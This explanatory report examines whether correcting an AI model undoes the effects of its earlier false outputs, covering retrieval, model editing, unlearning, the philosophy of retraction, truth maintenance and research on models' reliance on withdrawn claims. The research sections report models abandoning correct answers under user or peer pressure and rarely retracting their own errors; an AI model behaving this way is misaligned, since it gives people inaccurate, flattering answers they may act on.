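# Does correcting an AI model undo the effects of its earlier false outputs?

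## What can be corrected, and where can a false output go?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, as do the AI answers that now appear above search results. The models sometimes produce false statements, which this report calls *false outputs*. Some repeat an error in the training data, and others match no source. A *correction* is any change meant to stop the model from repeating a false output. Developers can correct a model in many ways, some much more expensive than others. But people often read, copy and act on a false output well before anyone notices the error. Its *downstream effects* (beliefs, documents, decisions) mostly lie outside the system the developer can change.

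In a hypothetical case, a planner at a haulage firm asks an AI model how much weight a bridge can carry. The model answers 40 tonnes, but the limit is 20. The planner copies the figure into a route plan, the roads authority issues a permit based on that plan, and a lorry well over the real limit crosses the bridge. The developer later corrects the model so that it answers 20 tonnes.

### Weights, context and retrieved documents

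The *weights* are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. There are billions of them, and no single one stores the bridge's limit. In Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023), Eric Mitchell, then a doctoral student working on the problem, said that a programmer can fix a bug in ordinary software by editing the source code, but a language model's developers do not know which weights to change when it makes a mistake. Answering a question does not change the weights, so the planner's chat did not teach the model that the bridge carries 40 tonnes. If the error came from the weights, it was there before the planner asked.

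The *context* is the text a model reads when producing a reply. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the data used in training. The context includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, any documents or search results, and the model's own earlier replies. Anthropic says that its interface for developers keeps nothing between requests by default, so the developer's software sends the whole history again each time. Developers may also write the earlier replies in that history themselves. In principle, a developer could therefore cut "40 tonnes" from the history before the model reads it again.

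Retrieved documents are a useful kind of context for correcting errors, because the index they come from is easy to change. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, paired a language model with a searchable index of 21 million short passages from Wikipedia. One network, the retriever, turned the question and the passages into lists of numbers and picked the passages that best fitted the question. The software joined each of these to the question, and a second network wrote the answer, weighing the predictions it made from each passage. The researchers updated the system's answers by replacing the index, without retraining the system.

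A system that retrieves documents still draws on its weights. On one standard set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that the system answered correctly 11.8 percent of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer, so the weights must have supplied at least part of it. This helps when the weights are right, but when they are wrong, a good document in the context does not always override them. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore supplied text that conflicts with what they learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) recounts a taxonomy that adds two more kinds of conflict, one between documents and one within the weights, where the same model answers differently when someone rephrases the question.

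Whether a model follows its prompt or what it learned in training can depend on wording alone. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave small open models a false claim, such as that grass is purple, and varied only how the prompt presented it. Qwen2.5-7B followed the claim about 90 percent of the time when the prompt stated it as definite and 14 percent of the time when the prompt called it an unverified rumour. Naming a credible source, citing evidence or reporting a consensus also changed the answers, but replacing "I might be wrong" with "I am certain" made almost no difference in that model. The researchers then swapped some internal values between matching prompts without changing the text, which reproduced between 30 and 68 percent of the shift, depending on the model. This is decent evidence that these networks use some internal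 signal of how authoritative a text sounds. The models had only 3 to 8 billion weights, so the exact rates may not carry over to the chatbots most people use, but the phrasing of a correction given in a prompt will probably still matter.

The planner's route plan is a copy of some text in a file on somebody else's computer, so it belongs to none of these three. Opening the file does not query the model again, and the model does not read the file unless someone uploads it or a search brings it up. The developer usually has no record that the file exists. Changing the weights, the context or the index changes what the system writes next, but it does not change the plan, which was written last month.

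### The kinds of correction, from lightest to heaviest

The smallest correction is an apology in the chat. The planner objects, and the model replies that it was wrong and that the limit is 20 tonnes. This only adds a few words to the context of one conversation, which still contains the wrong figure. The reply is a *retraction*, in which a speaker stops vouching for a statement, and it does not undo the statement's consequences.

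A developer can also change the model's instructions or add a filter. Instructions are text placed in the context of every conversation, and a filter is a separate program that stops some outputs from reaching the user. Neither changes whatever in the weights produced the error. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) classes both as suppression rather than removal, and describes such instructions as generally imprecise. Mitchell's group tried a more selective variant, which he compared to a notebook of corrections in the model's back pocket. It keeps a list of facts outside the weights and overrides the model when a listed topic comes up.

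Google made a correction at this level in January 2026, after The Guardian reported that its AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, gave misleading ranges for liver tests. According to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026), Google stopped showing summaries for two queries about the normal range but maintained that in many instances the information was not inaccurate. The removal covered only specific flagged phrases, as Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) pointed out, so it is unclear what a patient who words the same question differently would see.

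Correcting a source document changes what the system retrieves. If the 40 came from an out-of-date page on the county's website, the county can fix the page, and later answers should improve once the system picks up the new version. This only works if there is a faulty page to fix. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, in Search Engine Journal, describes a German case in which there was none. An AI-written answer from Google, which appeared in three versions, linked a doctor in the Aachen area to a serious criminal allegation and to court proceedings that were real but involved a different man. The doctor explained the mix-up to Google in late August 2026, and Google replied that it would take no action. In late September a court in Aachen issued an emergency order barring Google from repeating the answer. Google can still challenge the order. Correcting a web page could not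 have fixed the error, because the system had combined true facts about two people.

*Model editing* changes selected weights in a model to replace one stored fact with another. Making the change precise is difficult. Mitchell gives the example of teaching a model that Rishi Sunak was the British prime minister. If the change is too small, the model gives the new answer only for one form of the question. If it is too large, the model also names Sunak as the prime minister of India.

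*Unlearning* is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain training data. Bogen and colleagues write that, in practice, most unlearning methods for models that generate text only make the unwanted output less likely.

Retraining goes further and builds a new set of weights from data that leaves out the faulty text. Researchers often call this the "gold standard", but it is often too expensive for today's largest models. It also removes only the faulty text that the developer can find. Bogen and colleagues note that a model may still produce a telephone number after retraining without any text that contains it, because it has learned from other numbers what such numbers look like. A false bridge limit could return in the same way. If the model produced a limit of 40 tonnes because many bridges of that type carry that much, the data may contain no faulty text to leave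 out.

Withdrawing the model is the most drastic measure, and it stops all of that model's outputs, including the true ones. Bogen and colleagues think that requiring a developer to delete a whole model at one person's request would likely be an extreme reading of European data protection law. One wrong bridge limit would hardly justify withdrawal either. If the developer had published the weights, copies that other people had downloaded would also keep running.

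Each successive measure requires more resources from the developer and changes the system more deeply, but has no more effect outside it. Bogen and colleagues describe the control that unlearning provides as "localized to the model", because broader control would require anticipating what people do with outputs in an unbounded number of settings. They were thinking mainly of future misuse, but the point seems even stronger for outputs that people have already used, since it is too late to anticipate that use.

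### Where a false output can go

The nearest place a false output can go is the rest of the same conversation, because the reply goes back into the context at every turn. In long chats, some systems replace the early turns with an automatic summary, which could keep the figure in the context after the original reply has dropped out. Text that accumulates in a conversation can change a model's answers, at least in older models. Financial Express' *Why AI still gets things wrong, even when it sounds confident* describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly gave false statements to seven models. GPT-3.5 at first rejected 96 of 100, but it accepted 18 of those 96 after 50 repetitions in the same chat. Newer models did much better, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet affirming roughly 0.08 percent. The user did the repeating in that experiment, so it is weak evidence of how much a model relies on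 its own mistakes.

A false output can also remain in stored memory after its conversation ends. ChatGPT can save details from a chat and use them in later ones. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not automatically delete a memory saved from it, and deleting the memory does not remove mentions of the same information from past chats. The option "Don't mention this again" makes future references less frequent but leaves the source in place. To clear something completely, the user has to go through saved memories, the memory summary, regular and archived chats, files and connected apps. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, files that the user saved separately also remain after the chat is deleted. Deleting one copy of a false output can therefore leave others in place, even when a single company controls all of them.

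Outside the product, a false output usually first affects what somebody believes, and sometimes that person acts on the belief without it passing through any document. In 2026 three hikers used Google's Gemini to plan a climb of Mount Shasta in California and needed rescuing after spending a night in a canyon. The county sheriff claimed that Gemini had advised them to take much less food and water than the route required, though Financial Express cautions that it is unclear how much of the episode was due to the chatbot and how much to the hikers.

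A claim spreads further in a document because readers attribute it to the document's author. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI errors embarrassed governments after machine-written text or citations got into official or quasi-official papers. Readers of such a paper see a ministry's name on the claim and may never learn that a model wrote it.

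False outputs can also enter decisions. The closest real parallel to the bridge permit comes from Kingsland, Georgia, a city of 20,000. Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* reports that the city manager had ChatGPT draft an ordinance on data centres, which the council passed 3–0 in March 2026. The ordinance named a Heavy Industrial zoning district that the city's code reportedly does not have. The council rescinded it two months later, after it emerged that there had been no public hearing. The nonexistent district was apparently not the reason, and no change to ChatGPT played any part. The council had also approved, almost word for word, an earlier package on water rules written by ChatGPT. That package contained a $25 annual fee that the city's water superintendent later called an error, because the fee was supposed to be charged only once.

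A false output can also end up in training data. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves the relevant setting on. By default, it does not train on content from business accounts. Published text can also enter other developers' training data. The false figure may then influence the weights of a model that the original correction did not affect.

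### What each correction touches in the bridge example

The table assumes that the planner has already copied the figure, the authority has issued the permit and the lorry has crossed.

| Correction | The original chat | Answers in new chats | The planner's belief | Route plan, permit and crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology in the chat | Adds 20 below the old 40 | No | If the planner reads it | No |
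| Changed instruction or filter | Can change or block later replies | Where the rule covers the question | No | No |
| Corrected source document | If the system searches again | If the system retrieves the page | No | No |
| Edit to the weights | Can change later replies; 40 stays in the context | Where the edit covers the question | No | No |
| Unlearning | Can change later replies; 40 stays in the context | Makes 40 less likely | No | No |
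| Retraining | Can change later replies; 40 stays in the context | If 40 came from text the developer left out | No | No |
| Withdrawal of the model | Ends the replies | Ends this model's answers | No | No |

An apology is the weakest correction, but it is the only one that directly reaches the planner who copied the figure, and only if the planner is still in the chat. The planner doesn't see the stronger corrections being made, and would have to ask again or hear from someone else to find out that the answer had changed.

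Every entry in the last column is "No" because different people hold those items. The planner can amend the route plan and the authority can revoke the permit, if somebody tells them about the error. Either step would be a *reversal*, a change to the consequence itself, and neither requires the developer to have corrected anything. A day before the crossing, telephoning the authority would have done more good than updating the model's weights. After the crossing, an engineer can inspect the bridge for damage and the firm can pay for repairs, but nobody can undo the crossing.

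## How does retracting a claim differ from undoing its consequences?

In the bridge example, the model can take back the figure of 40 tonnes in one sentence, but the lorry has already crossed. Philosophers of language explain this difference by treating speech as a kind of action. People promise, order, warn and assert by saying things. These are *speech acts*, and an *assertion* is the act of putting a claim forward as true. Suppose that a colleague, rather than a chatbot, had told the planner that the bridge carries 40 tonnes. The colleague would then owe the planner a reason for the figure if asked, and the planner could repeat it on the colleague's authority. A retraction ends this arrangement.

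### What a retraction cancels

Caponetto's *Actually, Scratch That!* starts from J. L. Austin's distinction between what a speaker does in saying something and what the speaker causes by saying it. Someone who tells a friend in trouble "I will help you" makes a promise, which creates an obligation, and also makes the friend feel relieved. Taking the promise back ends the obligation, but it doesn't change the fact that the friend turned down other offers of help in the meantime.

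Caponetto defines a retraction as a speech act that ends the *normative* effects of an earlier one, meaning the obligations, permissions and rights it created. The change applies only from the retraction onwards. A colleague who gives a figure on Monday and retracts it on Wednesday no longer has to defend it, but did have to on Tuesday, and may still be morally answerable to a planner who used it that day.

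Santos (2017), in *How to Dispel the Asymmetry Concerning Retraction*, describes a rule that the philosopher John MacFarlane proposed in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014). A speaker must retract an earlier assertion if it is not true as judged from the speaker's present situation. MacFarlane needed this wording for matters of taste. If a girl says at nine that her mother's fish soup is not tasty, but loves it at nineteen, she has to retract. A bridge's limit does not depend on taste, so here the rule just means that speakers should take back what turns out to be false. Retracting need not be an admission of fault, because a person can have good grounds for a claim that later proves wrong.

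The rule is disputed. Santos mentions newer data suggesting that retraction and falsity are less closely connected than MacFarlane assumed. Kukla also points out, in *The Ethics of Retraction*, that people can retract claims they still believe, perhaps because they no longer want to be responsible for them. So when a chatbot says "I take that back," the planner does not learn that the limit is 20, or even that 40 is wrong. The planner needs a new assertion for that, so a useful apology from a chatbot contains both a retraction and a new assertion.

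Caponetto separates retraction from two other ways of going back on one's words. *Annulment* is a finding that a speech act was never valid, although people took it to be. If a fake priest conducts a wedding, a later annulment finds that the couple were never married. *Amendment* keeps the act but changes its content or its strength. At the O. J. Simpson trial, a witness first said that a woman had "clung" to him and then that she had "collapsed" on him, which changed the content. A chatbot that changes "the limit is 40 tonnes" to "I think it's about 40, but check with the county" has reduced the claim's strength without withdrawing it.

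The difference matters more for the permit than for the chat. If the roads authority revokes the permit, the permit was valid until that day. If a court finds that the official had no power to issue it, it was never valid, and the haulage firm's legal position may be quite different, even though the bridge carried the same lorry in both cases.

### What remains after a retraction

Philosophers disagree about how much a successful retraction restores. In earlier work, Caponetto wrote that it should bring back the normative situation from before the retracted act. Kukla objects that retractions leave "normative debris". Someone who withdraws a proposal of marriage is no longer engaged, but the couple may already have invited guests and rearranged friendships, and having been engaged is not the same as never having been. In a later chapter, Caponetto argues more cautiously that a retraction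 closes off the effects of the earlier act without erasing them from history. The remaining disagreement looks small to an outsider, since both philosophers accept that the original words stay on the record and that their causal consequences can persist.

The bridge example includes what Kukla calls debris. After filing a route plan with the wrong limit and learning of the mistake, the planner has a duty to warn the authority. That duty would not exist if the model had never answered. Retracting the figure does not remove the duty, and may be how the planner learns of it.

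A retraction also has to reach someone. Caponetto notes that nobody can take back a promise to collect a friend from the airport by muttering a retraction alone on the couch. *Nevermind* (Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues, 2024) goes further and treats retractions as proposals, which the hearer can reject. Kukla rejects an earlier version of this view because it would mean that people who say "I retract" have not yet retracted anything. But Kukla agrees that the people most affected must accept a retraction in practice before it works, and that enough others must hear of it to keep the original claim from spreading.

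On any of these accounts, a developer who edits a model's weights without announcing it has not retracted anything. The planner has heard no admission or withdrawal, and no longer making a claim is different from taking it back. Google likewise removed the liver-test summaries without retracting them. The apology in the planner's chat is a retraction, but it did not correct the model's weights.

### Does a model assert anything?

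The discussion so far assumes that the chatbot's "40 tonnes" was an assertion. If it was not, the chatbot has nothing to retract, because Caponetto's conditions require that the retractor performed the original act. "I apologise, I was wrong" would only resemble a retraction.

In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) argue that philosophers should take seriously the view that chatbots can make assertions and that at least some of their current outputs qualify. One obvious reason is that people ask chatbots questions, get declarative answers, and pass them on as information. Chatbots also give reasons when asked. Developers train them to answer correctly, so describing the world is arguably part of what their outputs are for.

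Williams and Bayne also consider the objections weighty. One is that chatbots can't be held accountable in the usual way. Assertion is a social practice with rules, which people enforce by distrusting, criticising or avoiding those who break them. A chatbot has no standing to lose, though its developer does, so it lacks the reason to care that a colleague who invents bridge limits would have. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues more radically that models lack the intentions needed to give their words meaning. It still allows that people can use the outputs to acquire true beliefs and knowledge, and presumably they can acquire false beliefs in the same way.

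The answer depends largely on what an assertion is. MacFarlane, in *Papers*, an annotated list of his publications, sorts the existing accounts into four groups. To assert may be to express an attitude such as belief, to make a move defined by certain rules, to propose adding information to what the participants in a conversation take for granted, or to undertake a commitment. A chatbot seems to fit the proposal account best, since its reply offers information that the user can accept or reject. It fits the commitment account worst, because it is unclear what would hold it to a commitment. Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, takes roughly this view, arguing that machine outputs satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees.

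Other positions fall in between. *Chatting with Bots* ends by treating chatbots as "proto-assertors", which come close to asserting without fully doing so. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, explains conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe and connects it with how people learn from scientific instruments. An instrument such as a faulty weighbridge asserts nothing, so nobody expects it to retract its readings, but its owner should still repair it and tell the drivers who relied on it.

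*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces disputes about these systems' abilities to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. If this is right, better models alone probably won't settle whether models assert. Who can retract a statement depends on the answer, but the statement's consequences do not, since the planner's lorry crosses the bridge under every theory.

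### Who can retract for a model that no longer runs?

Developers replace models often, so the one that gave a false answer may be gone by the time anyone notices the error. Caponetto holds that people can retract only their own speech acts, so it seems that nobody is left to retract the answer. But she discusses a similar case. In 2018 Amnesty International's secretary general, Kumi Naidoo, signed a letter withdrawing an award that Amnesty had given Aung San Suu Kyi in 2009, before he held the post. Caponetto argues that Amnesty was the speaker both times and that individuals merely spoke for it.

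If a chatbot speaks for its developer in this way, the developer can retract "40 tonnes" long after switching the old model off, and could even use the new model to do so. If the old model spoke for itself, the new one can contradict its claim but not withdraw it. "The limit is 20" is then a new claim from a different source, though it is just as useful to the planner.

Companies may be reluctant to accept the role of speaker, since on Caponetto's account retracting a statement involves admitting responsibility for it. Her treatment of academic journals suggests a way round this. A journal that retracts a paper takes back its own act of publishing it, while the author remains committed to the paper's claims. A developer could likewise withdraw an output it had delivered to the public without first deciding whether the output was anybody's assertion. This seems the most workable arrangement,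 but the developer would still have to notify the people who received the output. A journal can do this by addressing a whole field, whereas a chatbot's false answer may have gone to one planner in a private chat.

### Withdrawing everything that rests on a claim

Even a perfect retraction withdraws only one statement, and the planner may already have drawn a dozen conclusions from it. Bussière-Caraes and colleagues model a retraction as a return to an earlier state of the conversation, which they compute from the record of what the participants said. Artificial intelligence researchers worked on a similar problem in the 1970s, for programs that reason step by step. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes algorithms that store the justification for each of a program's beliefs. When the program gives up a hypothesis, it uses those records to update the beliefs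 that depended on that hypothesis, without working everything out again.

A *truth maintenance system* of this kind keeps a *dependency graph*, which links every conclusion to its reasons. A conclusion may have several independent sets of reasons, and it stands as long as every reason in at least one set stands. When the program withdraws a premise, it checks each conclusion that directly depends on that premise. If a conclusion has no complete set of reasons left, the program withdraws it too and checks the conclusions that depend on it, continuing until there are no more to withdraw.

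Suppose the planner had kept such a graph. The lorry weighs 32 tonnes, and the firm also owns a 12-tonne truck. An engineer once tested the bridge with an 18-tonne load, and it held.

| Entry in the graph | Recorded reasons | After the planner withdraws "the limit is 40 tonnes" |
|---|---|---|
| The lorry can cross | The limit is 40 tonnes; the lorry weighs 32 | Withdrawn |
| The authority should grant the permit | The lorry can cross | Withdrawn |
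| The truck can cross | Either the limit is 40 tonnes and the truck weighs 12, or the bridge held 18 tonnes and the truck weighs 12 | Stands, because of the engineer's test |
| The authority granted the permit | The authority's register | Stands |

The truck example shows why it would be a mistake to discard everything the false figure influenced. The planner also had a good, independent reason to think the truck could cross.

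The program must also ignore circular reasons. Suppose the permit cites the route plan as evidence for the limit, and the planner later updates the plan to cite the permit. Each document now has a recorded reason, so a program that accepted circular reasons would keep both after the chatbot's answer was retracted. Doyle's algorithms therefore maintain beliefs with a "well founded basis", which means that support must lead back to something outside the loop. Official documents that cite each other can mislead human readers in the same way.

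The same records help locate an error. If the planner sees a road sign with a 20-tonne limit, the graph contains a contradiction, and the program can trace the assumptions behind each side. Doyle called this *dependency-directed backtracking*. Older programs typically undid their most recent choice first, even if it was unrelated to the contradiction, and Doyle reported that his method performed far better.

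The method works only if the records are complete. If the planner tells a driver over the phone that the bridge is fine for the lorry, and nobody notes where that came from, the driver will still believe it after the program withdraws it. The program can also withdraw a true conclusion if a record is missing, as it would have done with the truck if nobody had logged the engineer's test. This matters for AI models because a language model's weights don't contain a list of reasons for its claims, and most people who copy a chatbot's answer don't keep one either.

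The method's other limit is that it withdraws beliefs without changing past events. The last row of the table is correct because the authority did grant the permit, so a program that deleted this entry would make the planner's records less accurate. The program should instead remove the belief that the authority had good reason to grant the permit. The authority would still have to decide whether to revoke it.

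### Copies that outlive the correction

A dependency graph shows which conclusions rest on a false claim, but not how many copies of the claim are about or whether their number is rising. A simple equation helps with that. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are not fitted to any data. Let A be the number of *live copies*, meaning copies of the false claim that people can still find and reuse. It changes over time like this:

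dA/dt = s + (b − d)A

Here s is the number of new copies that come from the AI model each day. The rate b is how fast other people and systems copy the existing copies, and d is how fast copies disappear because someone deletes or amends them. Correcting the AI model sets s to 0. It leaves b and d alone, because they describe what everybody else does. If there are no copies at the start, the number after t days, while b and d differ, is

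A = s(e^((b − d)t) − 1)/(b − d)

Suppose the AI model produces 10 copies a day for 30 days before the developer corrects it. Suppose also that b is 0.01 and d is 0.03, so each day people make one new copy and remove three for every hundred in existence. About 226 copies remain on the day of the correction. The number then halves every 35 days, falling to about 31 after a hundred days.

If the two rates are swapped, people make three new copies a day for every hundred that exist and remove one. The AI model behaves as before, and the developer corrects it on the same day. About 411 copies exist at the correction, and the number doubles every 35 days. A hundred days later there are roughly 3,000, though the AI model has produced none since its correction.

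An earlier correction helps in both cases, but it cannot turn growth into decline. With the faster copying, a correction on day 15 would leave about 236 copies on day 30 instead of 411, and they would still double every 35 days. The number of copies will fall only if people copy the claim less or remove it faster. If an incomplete correction only cuts s from 10 a day to 1, the number of copies in the slow-copying case settles at about 50 instead of falling to zero.

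Real copying would not follow this equation for long. If the copies of a claim double every 35 days, everyone who wants to repeat it will eventually have done so, and some copies have far more readers than others. News of the correction might also change b and d, depending on how readers respond. The equation still shows that the number of copies can either fall or rise after the same correction.

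Unlike copies, decisions accumulate. In the earlier case where copies dwindle, if each live copy leads somebody to make one decision every thousand days, fewer than 4 decisions come before the correction and more than 11 come after it, from copies still in circulation. The total approaches 15 and does not fall when the copies disappear.

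## Does a model stop relying on a claim it has taken back in the same conversation?

The 40 stays in the context after the chatbot apologizes, and the model bases each new word on all of that text. If the planner asks again, a good model will probably say 20. But the old figure can still affect later answers, and the size of that effect varies widely between models.

### How the old figure keeps its influence

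A language model processes text in order, computing a set of numbers for each word, called its internal state. Through a mechanism called *attention*, the model uses these states to compute the states of later words. It computes the state for "40" before it reaches the correction and doesn't change it afterward, so the correction can affect only the states that come after it.

*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) measured how much a statement still affects a model's output after it has been corrected. Nine open models, the largest with 70 billion weights, read 200 short texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." They then continued the sentence "To confirm, the meeting is on". In the comparison texts, Thursday was the day of a dinner, so the models saw the word without the claim. In eight of the nine models, the withdrawn claim multiplied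 the odds of "Thursday" against "Monday" by about 2 to 10. The models did not necessarily answer Thursday most of the time, because very low odds can rise tenfold and still be low.

Ding also blocked parts of the attention mechanism to see how the old value reached the answer. In three models it came largely from the withdrawn sentence itself, while in the other six it came through later words, including those of the correction. How the value reaches the answer is less certain than the fact that it does, because one of Ding's advance predictions about the route failed. Either way, Ding concludes that adding a correction to the context works less well than removing the text it corrects.

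### How often models take back their own errors

Nobody can rely on the model to start the correction. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), Yang and Jia tested how often three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights retracted a wrong answer without prompting. They used questions that often produce errors, such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City." A model might answer "Hillary Clinton", who was born in Chicago. They kept a wrong answer only if the same model contradicted it when asked separately about the person's birthplace and profession. They then put the question and the wrong answer into the model's context and let it continue writing.

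The models retracted 11 to 26 percent of these wrong answers. On a second set of questions, which asked for the child of a little-known parent, they retracted 1.5 to 15 percent. Although the models could evidently produce the facts that refuted their answers, they mostly didn't produce them.

To find out why, Yang and Jia trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, to separate true from false answers to unrelated quiz questions. On the test questions, the probe's score was poor at predicting whether an answer was correct, but much better at predicting whether the model would retract it. Yang and Jia call this score the model's belief. They then shifted the internal state at the end of the answer, a technique called *steering*. The models retracted more than 70 percent of all answers when the shift was towards "false", and almost none when it was towards "true".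 This is good evidence that the internal signal helps cause retraction. But the 70 percent included correct answers, so the shift made the models more likely to retract without making them better at choosing what to retract.

The Llama model's retraction rate was low partly because it usually stopped writing straight after its answer. When Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the answer, which forced the model to continue, it retracted 57 percent of its wrong answers to the first set of questions, up from 26 percent. Training it on examples of correct retraction raised the rate to 85 percent. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, because these already retract often. The low rates they found therefore probably don't describe the chatbots that most people now use.

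The planner can also prompt a retraction by objecting, but models sometimes accept wrong objections. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four open models answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then showed them the answers of six simulated peers and asked again. In the baseline condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong answer.

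| Peers' answers | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed (baseline) | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| All wrong, and the same | 62.9% | – |
| All right | – | 51.5% |

Unanimous wrong peers therefore added 47 percentage points of harmful changes, while unanimous right peers added 19 points of helpful ones. Qu and colleagues point out that the peers gave no reasons, and that the questions a model gets wrong at first are probably harder. These figures are averages, and the models differed widely. Qwen2.5-7B followed a unanimous group more than 95 percent of the time whether it was right or wrong, Gemma-2-9B rarely changed its answer, and right peers affected Mistral-7B more than wrong ones did. All four models are fairly old and small, and they faced six peers rather than one planner. Still, an apology that follows an objection is weak evidence that the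 original figure was wrong, so the planner should check the sign at the bridge.

### Errors that follow earlier errors

A mistake in the context can also lead to new mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number attached to each. In every turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier replies to contain a chosen share of errors. They scored each turn only on whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so an earlier wrong total did not count against it.

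The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion weights handled a long, error-free history almost perfectly, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will tend to continue a history full of mistakes with another mistake. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

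Sums are a narrow test. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models the same tasks either in one message or piece by piece over several turns. Performance was 39 percent lower on average when the tasks came in pieces, and models that went wrong generally did not recover. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) disputes their explanation, arguing that the models misread what the user wants rather than lose ability. Neither explanation shows how much of the drop comes from the model's own earlier replies.

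Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested this directly with newer models. On a scale of 0 to 100, performance was 14 points lower in the piecemeal version for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16 points lower for Grok 4.5, both from 2026. These drops are somewhat smaller than the 19 points for the older GPT-4o. The researchers then replayed finished conversations, replacing every earlier reply from the model with "Acknowledged". On pass-or-fail tasks, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Filler as long as the original replies worked about equally well, so the benefit did not come from a shorter context.

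Some of those reversals are probably due to chance. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their most effective single-reply changes, only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times. Blanking the replies also made DeepSeek V3.2 considerably worse overall. Removing all the earlier replies discards useful work along with the errors.

For false facts in everyday use, the best figure comes from *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026). When GPT-5.2 continued real conversations, 27 of its 729 replies, or about 4 percent, repeated or relied on a false fact from an earlier reply. The figure is approximate because another AI model classified the replies and people checked only some of the classifications. In a related test, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text, and GPT-5.2 once apologised because "something clearly went wrong in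 my earlier replies". A model can evidently apologise for text it did not write if the context presents that text as its own.

### Summaries and stored memory

A claim can also remain in an automatic summary or a saved memory after the original reply is gone. When Huang and colleagues replaced each of the model's replies with a one-sentence summary, the answers were often as good as with the full transcript, or better. However, they measured the general quality of the answers, not whether corrections survived.

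A summary of a conversation might keep a false claim and drop its correction. Suppose the chatbot's first reply gives the limit as 40 tonnes, and its fourth corrects this to 20 and sets out a new route with different stops and times. A one-sentence summary of the first reply would probably include the 40, because the reply contains little else. A summary of the fourth might be "Provided a revised route and timetable." The context would then contain the false claim without its correction, which is worse than the original conversation. Stored memory can cause the same problem if the product saves the 40 before the planner objects and never updates the entry. The planner's next chat then begins with the wrong figure and no sign that anyone questioned it.

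The wording of the stored version strongly affects whether a model repeats a false claim. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) pressed small open models until they accepted false answers to questions they had been able to answer. The researchers then rewrote the history of 167 such conversations in two ways. The models gave the false answer again in 70 cases when the history presented it as fact and included the model's acceptance, and in 13 when the history presented it as an unverified quotation. A summary that records "the chatbot said 40 tonnes, unconfirmed" should therefore be much safer than one that records "limit: 40 tonnes".

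### Correcting in place or starting again

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) compared correcting a conversation with abandoning it, using 14 combinations of seven open models and two sets of multiple-choice questions. A simulated user insisted on a wrong answer over several turns. Shnaidman then tried different repairs and checked whether the model's answers went back to what they would have been without the pressure.

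Only 2 or 3 of the 14 combinations recovered fully when the user withdrew the claim, the developer instructed the model to ignore it, or the model checked its own answer. A neutral summary of the conversation restored 11, and a rebuilt statement of the task restored 12. Deleting the conversation restored all 14, as expected, because the model then received almost the same text as in the comparison. The test was strict, since a combination had to come close to normal on five measures at once, and many that failed had still improved.

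Evidence worked much better than instructions. When Shnaidman left the whole conversation in place but added trusted evidence for the right answer, accuracy rose from 37 to 93 percent. That evidence came from the benchmark, so it was better than most users could supply. Even so, a planner who pastes in the county's notice will probably do better than one who only tells the chatbot to forget the 40.

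Newer and larger models may gain little from restarting the conversation. Dutta and colleagues found a large benefit in Llama 3.2 3B, but no reliable benefit in the Qwen and DeepSeek models they tested the same way. The Llama model answered 16 of 46 questions correctly with the full conversation in its context and 42 of 46 with a neutral context. Six larger models, including GPT-OSS 120B, had accepted a false answer 87 times in total. When asked again, they answered correctly 79 times in the same conversation and 75 times in a fresh one.

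A restart can also discard the user's correction. Dutta and colleagues tried a rule that applied whenever a model reversed its answer. The software asked the question twice more in fresh contexts and kept the result only if the two answers agreed. On a separate set of 200 cases in which the user's correction was genuine, the two models tested gave the right answer 163 times without the rule and never with it, because the fresh contexts did not contain the user's evidence.

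The planner faces the same risk, because a new chat will probably produce the 40-tonne figure again if it came from the model's weights. The planner's best course is to open a new chat, give the limit as 20 tonnes with its source, and leave out the 40-tonne figure, so that the chat contains the correction without the earlier text that conflicts with it.

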